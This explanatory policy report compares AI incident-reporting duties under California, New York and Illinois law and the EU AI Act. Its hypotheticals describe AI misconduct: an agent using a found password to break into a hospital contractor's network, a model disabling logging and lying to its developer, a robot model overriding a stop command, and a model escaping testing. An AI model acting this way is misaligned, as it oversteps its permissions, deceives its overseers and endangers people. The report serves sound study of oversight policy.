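# Mandatory notification of regulators after AI safety incidents

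## What a mandatory notification duty is and what it might change

A mandatory notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority about a specified event within a set time. Airlines must report certain accidents to aviation authorities, hospitals must report severe errors to state agencies, and companies that lose personal data must often tell a privacy regulator. Some AI developers now have the same kind of duty. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require companies training the most powerful models to report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act also contains a notification duty.

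Such rules are scarce elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers places such as Australia, the United Kingdom and Israel. Of its 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 27 record a requirement or recommendation to make some kind of report, and the other 78 record that no rule exists.

Supporters of these duties expect them to inform officials and to change how developers behave. The second effect is much less obvious if the public never hears of the incident and nobody punishes the failure behind it.

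### The parts of a duty

Any notification duty has six parts: who must report, what triggers a report, the deadline, what the report must contain, who receives it and the penalty for not reporting. For example, under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that suffers a breach of personal data must tell the national data authority within 72 hours of learning about it. The company must describe the kinds of data and the number of people affected, and it risks a fine if it doesn't report.

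Lawmakers usually place the duty on businesses because businesses hold the records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that medical device manufacturers, which must report by law, file 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database.

The trigger is the event or finding that makes a report compulsory, and it varies widely between laws. In American rules on cyber incidents, the threshold ranges from a "serious impact" down to a "disruption", and some rules require a report when harm is only possible, according to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023), the law firm's summary of a government review. World Health Organization rules have a simpler trigger for smallpox, requiring a report for even a single case. *Stress-testing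 AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same treatment for a few AI events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The reporting clock is the time a company has to notify the regulator. American cyber incident rules allow anything from one hour to 60 days, and some require only that companies report "promptly", according to the law firm Wiley in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*. Much of this variation comes from the rules' different purposes. According to Skadden's summary, consumer protection and privacy rules allow a week to two months, while rules from agencies that protect national or economic security allow hours or days.

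A law can prescribe a form for the report or let the company decide what to write. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, has published a standard list of components for mandatory AI incident reports. The report may go to a regulator, the people affected, the public, or some combination of these. A company can face a penalty for failing to report an incident even if the incident itself broke no law. California's statute allows civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

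### Promises and internal rules

Companies can also tell the government about a danger voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) compared what leading developers had promised by November 2025. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the second level of the company's own safety scale. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five. Both promises concern a model's capabilities rather than accidents that have already happened, and either company can withdraw its promise.

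An internal escalation rule sends news of a problem from the engineer who sees it to someone in the company with the power to stop the system. OpenAI told the Institute that its plans include escalation thresholds and on-call staff, and that it had rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after finding the new version too flattering. Such a rule may well work faster than any statute, but management wrote it and decides when it applies, and nobody outside the company need ever learn the result.

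Voluntary schemes can be useful where companies want to take part. Wei and Heim think they suit near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Their weakness is low participation. When the US Federal Railroad Administration copied a successful aviation program for reporting near misses confidentially, 23 of the country's 800 railroad companies joined.

### Five points where people still decide

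The legal obligation is automatic in that once the trigger occurs, management cannot lawfully stay silent. But people still have to make judgments at every step leading to a report, and again after it.

In a hypothetical case, the law requires an AI developer to tell a regulator within 72 hours of discovering that one of its models has entered an outside computer system without permission and created a serious risk to people. During a test on a Friday night, the company's coding agent (a model that carries out software tasks on its own) finds a password in an old file. It signs in to the network of a firm that services hospital pumps, opens some files and logs out.

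A company can report an incident only if someone notices it. Monitoring software might flag an unusual login early on Saturday along with 400 other oddities, and the engineer on call might close the alert as a false alarm. If a colleague happens to reopen the log on Tuesday for an unrelated reason, the company can still report the incident. Otherwise there will be no report, and probably no one in a position to complain about its absence. Gomez and colleagues applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents and also found that a trigger works only if someone holds the data it relies on and the law has defined the harm. For example, a developer may see its model help with a weapon and never find out whether anyone used it.

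Then the company must classify the event. The engineer thinks access to pump settings plainly endangered patients, but the company's lawyer points out that the agent changed nothing. "Serious risk" could support either view, and real disputes of this kind can take a long time to resolve. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that four years after Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law for critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

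Vague wording also gives reluctant companies an excuse not to report. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers, under unclear rules about which defect documents they had to hand over, denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for a fault it had disputed. Clear wording can still leave an event out. California's law did not cover the 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

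Suppose the lawyer agrees on Friday that the incident must be reported. The 72-hour deadline depends on what counts as discovery. If it is the software's alert, the deadline passed early on Tuesday, before the colleague had opened the log. If it is the colleague's reading of the log, the report is due that Friday afternoon. If it is the lawyer's conclusion, the company has until Monday.

Whoever writes the report can describe the same incident accurately in different ways, such as "Our agent broke into a hospital contractor's network" or "a test account briefly accessed a third-party service and altered no data". An official who reads only the second description may not follow up. A prescribed form limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. Wei and Heim suggest a short early notice for severe incidents, which the company can amend as it investigates.

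The last step is deciding what to do. The regulator might call the pump firm, demand the logs, or file the notice and do nothing more. The developer might suspend its tests, or delete one old password and continue. A duty to notify does not by itself determine what either of them does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against assuming that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability" in its slides for a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum has an interest in the matter because its members are among the companies that would be subject to such mandates, but the warning still holds.

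### The case made in California

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill and asked a group of scholars for advice. They responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). SB 53, the law that now contains California's notification duty, was an attempt to carry out their recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

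Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies will not stop every serious accident, and that developers know far more than officials about what goes wrong. Reports narrow that gap and can reveal kinds of harm that no official thought to list. The prospect of reporting may also push companies to fix faults before they become expensive. Pooled reports can expose a weakness that several systems share, and standard forms make it easier for government and industry to act together. Bommasani and colleagues expect the cost to be modest compared with other kinds of regulation, because a company has to file only after an incident.

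Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, so that trivial reports don't overwhelm officials. But a narrow list will miss many surprises, and learning about those was supposed to be a main benefit of notification. The system is also expensive for the government if officials read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits would probably be far larger.

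They acknowledge the problem of under-reporting, the failure to report events that the law covers. Compliance has been low even under some mandatory systems, such as the one for adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work best where companies and regulators both want the problem fixed, or where the law gives some protection to those who report. They favor requiring developers to report and inviting users to do so. They would also allow confidential reports and share anonymized findings with other companies where those would help.

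Nearly all the evidence for these claims comes from other industries, since there were almost no AI reporting mandates in mid-2025. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) still listed making sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents as one of California's unfinished tasks.

### Four ways a duty could change behavior

A notification duty could make a company take more care in advance. A developer that expects to report a break-in has a reason to clear out old passwords before a test. The strength of that reason depends on what the company thinks will follow the report. Even if nothing follows, the duty might have some effect, because staff who must explain a failure have to look for its cause. Being watched might also make a company more careful. *Notification of Data Security Breaches* (Schwartz and Janger, 2007) proposed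 an outside body that would scrutinize each firm's decision whether to tell its customers about a breach, and would let the firm know it was doing so.

The duty could also work by prompting the authority to act. In the invented case, an official could warn the pump firm that same evening, whatever the developer chose to do. California's legislature made this point when it found that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond" (findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Verstraete and Zarsky (2021) point out in *Optimizing Breach Notification* that speed matters much more for this purpose than for deterrence, because a late notice can still embarrass a company but comes too late to limit the damage.

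A notification duty might also help developers learn from each other's incidents. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's, so one developer's report may help others prevent the same incident. Most of these lessons would come from near misses, which a duty triggered only by confirmed harm would exclude. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. They also warn against combining learning and punishment in one system, since people volunteer less information when they expect a fine.

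Finally, there is public pressure from customers, investors, journalists and legislators. Its effect is uncertain even when an incident is widely known. Verstraete and Zarsky cite a survey in which just over 10% of people left a company after learning that it had exposed their data, and they note that share prices tend to recover soon after a breach.

A confidential report does not by itself put public pressure on a firm. California's statute, for example, exempts incident reports from public records requests, as the text on the legal database Counsel Stack shows. But firms that fear for their reputation have a reason to hide breaches, especially where they can plausibly claim that the law does not require a notice, and confidential reporting weakens that reason.

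"Notification alone" here means that the authority learns of the event and the law punishes concealment. It does not include publicity or enforcement (orders or penalties for the failure that caused the incident). A law that makes companies write to every affected customer tests notification and publicity together, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of a confidential report to a state office. If a regulator begins collecting reports in the same year that it begins fining careless firms, the fines may have caused any improvement.

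Several kinds of evidence help show whether notification alone has any effect. Legal texts set out what a company must report and when it may lawfully stay silent. Case reports from 2026 show how developers and officials handled real events, but there are too few cases to estimate rates. Economic models show when honest reporting is profitable for a self-interested firm, given assumptions about detection and fines. Laboratory experiments test whether people in a similar position, usually with small stakes, behave as the models predict. The long records of bank and aviation reporting show what companies file, and what authorities do with it, once a duty has become routine. Audits compare the reports on file with a separate count of events to measure how many go unreported. Before-and-after studies of new reporting laws address the question most directly because they compare conduct with and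 without the duty, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

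## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California acted first, when its governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. The law took effect at the start of 2026.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced the act's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The amendment takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley treats this version as final in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

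The third law is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 California's notification duty was the only one of the three in force.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions almost word for word. All three laws cover the same companies and use the same trigger for reporting. They differ mainly in the reporting deadline, the authority that receives the report and the penalties.

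### Which developers must report

The laws apply to frontier models, meaning foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other material changes to an earlier model, so a company could apparently cross the threshold by modifying an existing model.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes that mark during 2027 becomes large in 2028.

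All three laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. A startup with a huge training run and little revenue would break the law by failing to report an incident, yet none of the three laws sets a fine for that.

New York's law is slightly narrower than the others. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there.

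### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A critical safety incident is any one of four events, and three of them require actual harm.

| Event | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
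| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

The definitions of two of these events use the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

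The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Gomez and colleagues wanted any theft of model weights to be reportable. Under these conditions, the state laws don't require a report if nobody gets hurt, even if the stolen weights belong to the most capable model in the world. An autonomous cyberattack that injures no one and does $900 million of damage also seems not to be reportable. The laws require harm from a risk that has "materialized", which most naturally means that the damage must reach the $1 billion threshold.

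The threshold for loss of control is much lower, since one injury is enough, but none of the three laws defines the term. If a model injures someone while following a careless instruction, its developer can argue that the model was under control.

Only the fourth event can bring a near miss to the government's attention. Suppose a model switches off a logging tool during ordinary coding work and then gives its developer a false account. Nobody designed the task to provoke deception, so the exception for evaluations does not apply. The developer must still decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and reasonable engineers could disagree. Deceiving a customer would not count, because the deception must be aimed at the developer.

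From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### California's deadlines and penalties

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. The law does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, or how sure that person must be.

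The developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But this duty applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If thieves steal a model's weights and threaten to use them against a hospital, the theft does not qualify until it has led to death or injury, so the 24-hour rule would not require the developer to warn anyone beforehand.

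The report has four parts:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer could provide the information SB 53 requires in a few sentences. The law does not require the developer to name the model, explain the cause, say how many people were injured or describe what it has done since. The developer may amend its report if more information emerges, but doesn't have to.

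A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the definition of "large". Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

SB 53 sets no penalty for the incident itself. But each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek the same penalty if the company breaks its own framework. A company that reports an incident honestly might therefore provide evidence that it broke its framework, and SB 53 gives no immunity to companies that report. Because the frameworks are also enforceable, any effects of the California law can't be attributed to notification alone.

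A misleading report could also violate SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the company's management of it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Who sees the reports

Cal OES, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, collects AI reports through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially.

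Under SB 53, the agency must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. The law does not specify what the agency should do next, and gives it no power to inspect a developer, demand logs or order a repair. If an official thinks a report shows that people are in danger, the main option the law provides is to pass the report on.

Cal OES or the attorney general may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list of recipients does not include other AI developers, so SB 53 provides no direct way to warn one company about what another has reported.

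The California Legislature justified exempting incident reports from public records requests by finding that disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own account.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This could show how many incident reports arrive and roughly what they concern. But the law covers so few companies that officials may have to leave out most of the detail to keep incident reports anonymous.

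Officials in different states may also want to compare the reports they receive. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that they exchange confidential AI safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

### Regular summaries of internal risks

Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. All three laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months by default, even if no incident has occurred.

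In California, a company can choose a different reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing. New York and Illinois require the state office to agree to the change.

Officials could learn from a summary about a danger that no incident report would cover. For instance, a company might find that its latest model could disable the monitoring on its own servers, although the model has never done so. How much officials learn depends on how candid the company is, because the law requires it to send the state only a summary of its assessment.

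California restricts these summaries more tightly than incident reports. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that lets officials forward incident reports does not mention the summaries. New York's law, however, lets its office share the summaries it receives with other government bodies.

### Employees and members of the public

Employees may know about an incident that their company decides not to report. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the act, or that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A developer also may not use a contract to prevent such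 disclosures.

Large developers must provide a way for these employees to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Developers must update the employee on the investigation every month and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees not covered by this rule.

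SB 53's list of recipients to whom employees can make protected disclosures does not include Cal OES, the agency that collects incident reports. An engineer who wants to report a concealed incident to Cal OES would have to look to California's general whistleblower law for protection. Illinois included its emergency agency in the equivalent list and amended its general whistleblower statute to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new act in good faith. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

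Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in all three states, but they will rarely know enough to tell whether an event meets the definition.

### New York's 72-hour clock and its new office

Hochul originally proposed California's terms for New York, with a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders won a shorter deadline and a reporting duty that began earlier, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

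The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline runs from either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or the moment the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

A company will usually have the facts before it reaches a formal determination. The New York State Senate's text joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one controls, so a developer could try to argue that it may wait for its own determination. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the second starting point almost useless, but clearer drafting would have prevented the argument.

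The reasonable-belief test also makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by putting off a decision about whether an incident occurred, because the reporting period starts when the company learns the facts.

Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT. Large developers pay its costs. They must also file a statement with it that identifies their owners and contact people, and renew it every two years. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or contains false information.

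New York asks for the same four items as California and also exempts incident reports from public records requests. DIGIT may share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Its first annual report is due on January 1, 2028.

The largest difference from California is that DIGIT can adopt regulations to implement the act. It may also consider requiring more information where that would help safety and transparency. The act specifically mentions information after a critical safety incident, so New York could require a follow-up report on causes and repairs. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power to add to the four items the law requires.

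*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment on September 21. Hochul also said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which goes well beyond the reporting requirements mentioned in the act's rulemaking section. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10.

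A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her office can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation, including a failure to report, and up to $3 million for each later one.

Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, describes a further bill that would go beyond reporting to include independent audits, closer scrutiny of how companies develop models, and possible limits on their computing resources. The bill had not become law when she wrote in November.

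### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois also allows 72 hours, but its law omits New York's reference to a determination, which removes the ambiguity. The 72 hours start only when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a safety incident has occurred.

The developer must send its report to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The attorney general can sue if the report is incomplete. The maximum penalties match New York's.

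Levi and colleagues note that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework both begin in 2028. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or receive pay that depends on the audit's result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

An audit could reveal incidents that a company failed to report, but it is unclear whether auditors must look for them. The audit clause covers compliance with the section on frameworks, public model reports and internal-use summaries, and incident reporting is in a different section. However, the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor would have good reason to examine the company's incident records. Another clause, about federal standards that could replace the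 Illinois rules, refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting" as though the act required them.

The main differences between the three laws are as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general |
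| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts at | Discovery | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Public records exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
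| First annual report | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

### One incident under three clocks

The deadlines can fall far apart, as a hypothetical case shows. A large frontier developer uses its newest model to run robots in its own laboratory and operates the same model in all three states. At 10 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a technician orders a robot arm to stop, but it keeps moving and breaks her wrist. Her manager cuts the power and assumes the stop button was faulty.

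At 3 p.m. on Wednesday, March 3, an engineer reads the logs and finds that the button worked and the model received the command, but the model overrode it and carried on with its task. At 11 a.m. on Tuesday, March 9, the company's safety committee formally concludes that loss of control of the model caused a bodily injury.

In Illinois, the logs probably provide enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the report is due by 3 p.m. on Saturday, March 6. New York's deadline is the same if the reasonable-belief test controls, but it would be 11 a.m. on Friday, March 12, if the company could wait for its committee's determination.

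California's deadline depends on the meaning of "discovering". The report is due on March 18 if the engineer discovered the incident on March 3, or on March 24 if the company discovered it only when the committee reached its conclusion. In the second case, Cal OES could learn of an injury in California more than two weeks after Illinois officials did, unless the company filed early or another state shared the information.

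Suppose the engineer also realizes at 5 p.m. on March 3 that the same model is running robots next to workers at a second site and could ignore a stop command there too. If that amounts to an imminent risk of serious injury, all three laws require the company to tell an appropriate authority by 5 p.m. on Thursday, March 4. The reporting sections do not require the company to switch off the second site's robots, although doing so at once would be more useful than any report.

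The filing to Cal OES might eventually read: "On March 1, a robot controlled by one of our models did not stop when instructed and injured an employee. This was a loss of control causing bodily injury. The model was in internal use." That covers all four items but omits the override and the second site.

If the arm had missed the technician by an inch, the logs would record the same failure, but nobody would have been injured. The company would then not have to report the incident in any of the three states, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that met the fourth definition.

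### Federal law

Congress could replace these state duties, since a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. SB 53 includes a clause stating that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

New York enacted its law in December 2025, shortly after an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. States that did not comply with the order risked losing federal broadband funding, according to Government Technology. This threat may discourage legislatures from passing new laws, but existing statutes remain in force.

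Illinois went ahead with its law seven months later. Governor JB Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. New York was still building its reporting system in November 2026.

All three laws also let the state accept compliance with federal incident reporting standards instead of its own, provided a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets standards at least roughly as strict. In New York, the developer would still have to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when filing it. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required comparable independent audits.

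California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. If such a contract required secrecy about a model's failures, the developer might have a lawful reason not to tell Cal OES about an incident. The New York and Illinois laws have no equivalent clause.

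## The European Union's duty for the most capable general-purpose models

The EU's notification duty for AI developers is older than the American ones. It comes from Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Any company that provides a model with systemic risk must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them.

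The article gives no deadline in days and prescribes no form. Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which most leading American developers have signed.

### Who must report, and to whom

A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This definition applies regardless of where the company is based or how much revenue it has. Article 55 also covers models whose weights anyone can download.

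The AI Act's current text defines a systemic risk as one specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely, for example through the many products that use the same model. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the act's capability test, and the Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER V*).

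Incident reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Officials must handle the reports under the act's confidentiality rules.

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU to check that the developer has met its Article 55 duties. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the act, they must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office could learn of an unreported incident this way, but only if the representative hears about it.

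Providers of models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so an incident in late 2026 that involves only an older model might not be reportable yet.

### A definition written for AI systems

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes at least one of these harms, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
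- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This trigger is much broader than the one in the American state laws. If a user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, for example, the death could count as a serious incident in the EU but would be hard to fit into any of the four events on the states' list. The EU definition still requires harm, so it leaves out near misses.

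The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in terms of AI systems, while Article 55 regulates models. A model is the trained component, and a system is the working product around it, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, replaces "AI system" in the definition with "GPAI model" (general-purpose AI model). This substitution makes sense of Article 55, but it isn't in the act's text.

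The wording of the duty affects who has to report. Suppose a hospital builds a scheduling tool on a developer's model, and a bug in the hospital's own code deletes an urgent appointment and the patient dies. The AI system has malfunctioned, but the model inside it worked properly. *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the act, describes the duty as arising when the development or use of the model causes a serious incident. Under that wording, the model's developer probably wouldn't have to report the hospital's bug.

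### Models not yet on the market

Whether the duty applies is much less clear when an unreleased model causes harm. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, adds that the act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models at this stage. So if a new model escaped from a test environment a week before launch and wrecked another company's servers, its developer could argue that Article 55 did not apply. The American state laws have no such exclusion.

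The exclusion in Article 2(8) probably applies to an entirely new model. Recital 115 suggests otherwise, because it mentions the "development" of a model as well as its use, but a recital can only help interpret an article and can't override it.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator might argue that a laboratory test became a real-world test once the model reached someone else's network. The exclusion also applies only before release, so a company that already sells a model and keeps experimenting with an internal version, perhaps one without the usual safeguards, would have a weaker case for not reporting an incident.

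### How signatories must look for incidents

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies details that Article 55 leaves open. It sets out ten commitments on safety and security, the ninth of which covers serious incidents. Signatories promise to track, document and report incidents throughout a model's life, including its development before release. The act itself may not cover some of these incidents.

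Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, companies that build on or modify the model, and other third parties which channels they can use to report incidents.

Signatories must also consider a longer list of monitoring methods, which includes:

- anonymous reporting channels
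- rewards for people who find faults
- searches of known malware for signs that someone used the model
- logs that protect users' privacy
- monitoring of reasoning that the model produces but outsiders can't see

These are examples, so a signatory can choose among them. Samwald and colleagues explain that evidence about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the company realizes anything happened. A company that starts collecting information only after an incident may no longer have the logs.

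### What a report must contain

California asks for four short items. Under Measure 9.2 of the Code, a full report has nine, and the first seven must be in the initial report:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and the people or groups who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. the available material on the model's part in it
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response
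7. what, if anything, the company recommends that the authorities do

The eighth item is an analysis of the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The ninth is any related pattern the company has found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. Near misses don't trigger a report by themselves, so this is one of the few ways the AI Office might learn about them.

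A company only has to provide all this "to the best of their knowledge", but it must record which information it doesn't have yet. The level of detail can vary with the severity of the incident. These rules leave some room for vague answers, but much less than California's do.

### The Code's deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the initial report according to the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
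|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

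The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after it hears about the incident. A company must also report if it suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The Code allows later reports "in exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define those circumstances. It uses "business days" elsewhere but only "days" here, so weekends presumably count.

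Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches. Samwald and colleagues added them, but their glossary gives the act's definitions priority in any conflict. If thieves copied a model's weights and did nothing else, a signatory could therefore argue that no serious incident had occurred. That reading would make the Code's explicit mention of stolen weights nearly pointless, and it would be hard to reconcile with the signatory's promise to read the Code in light of its purpose.

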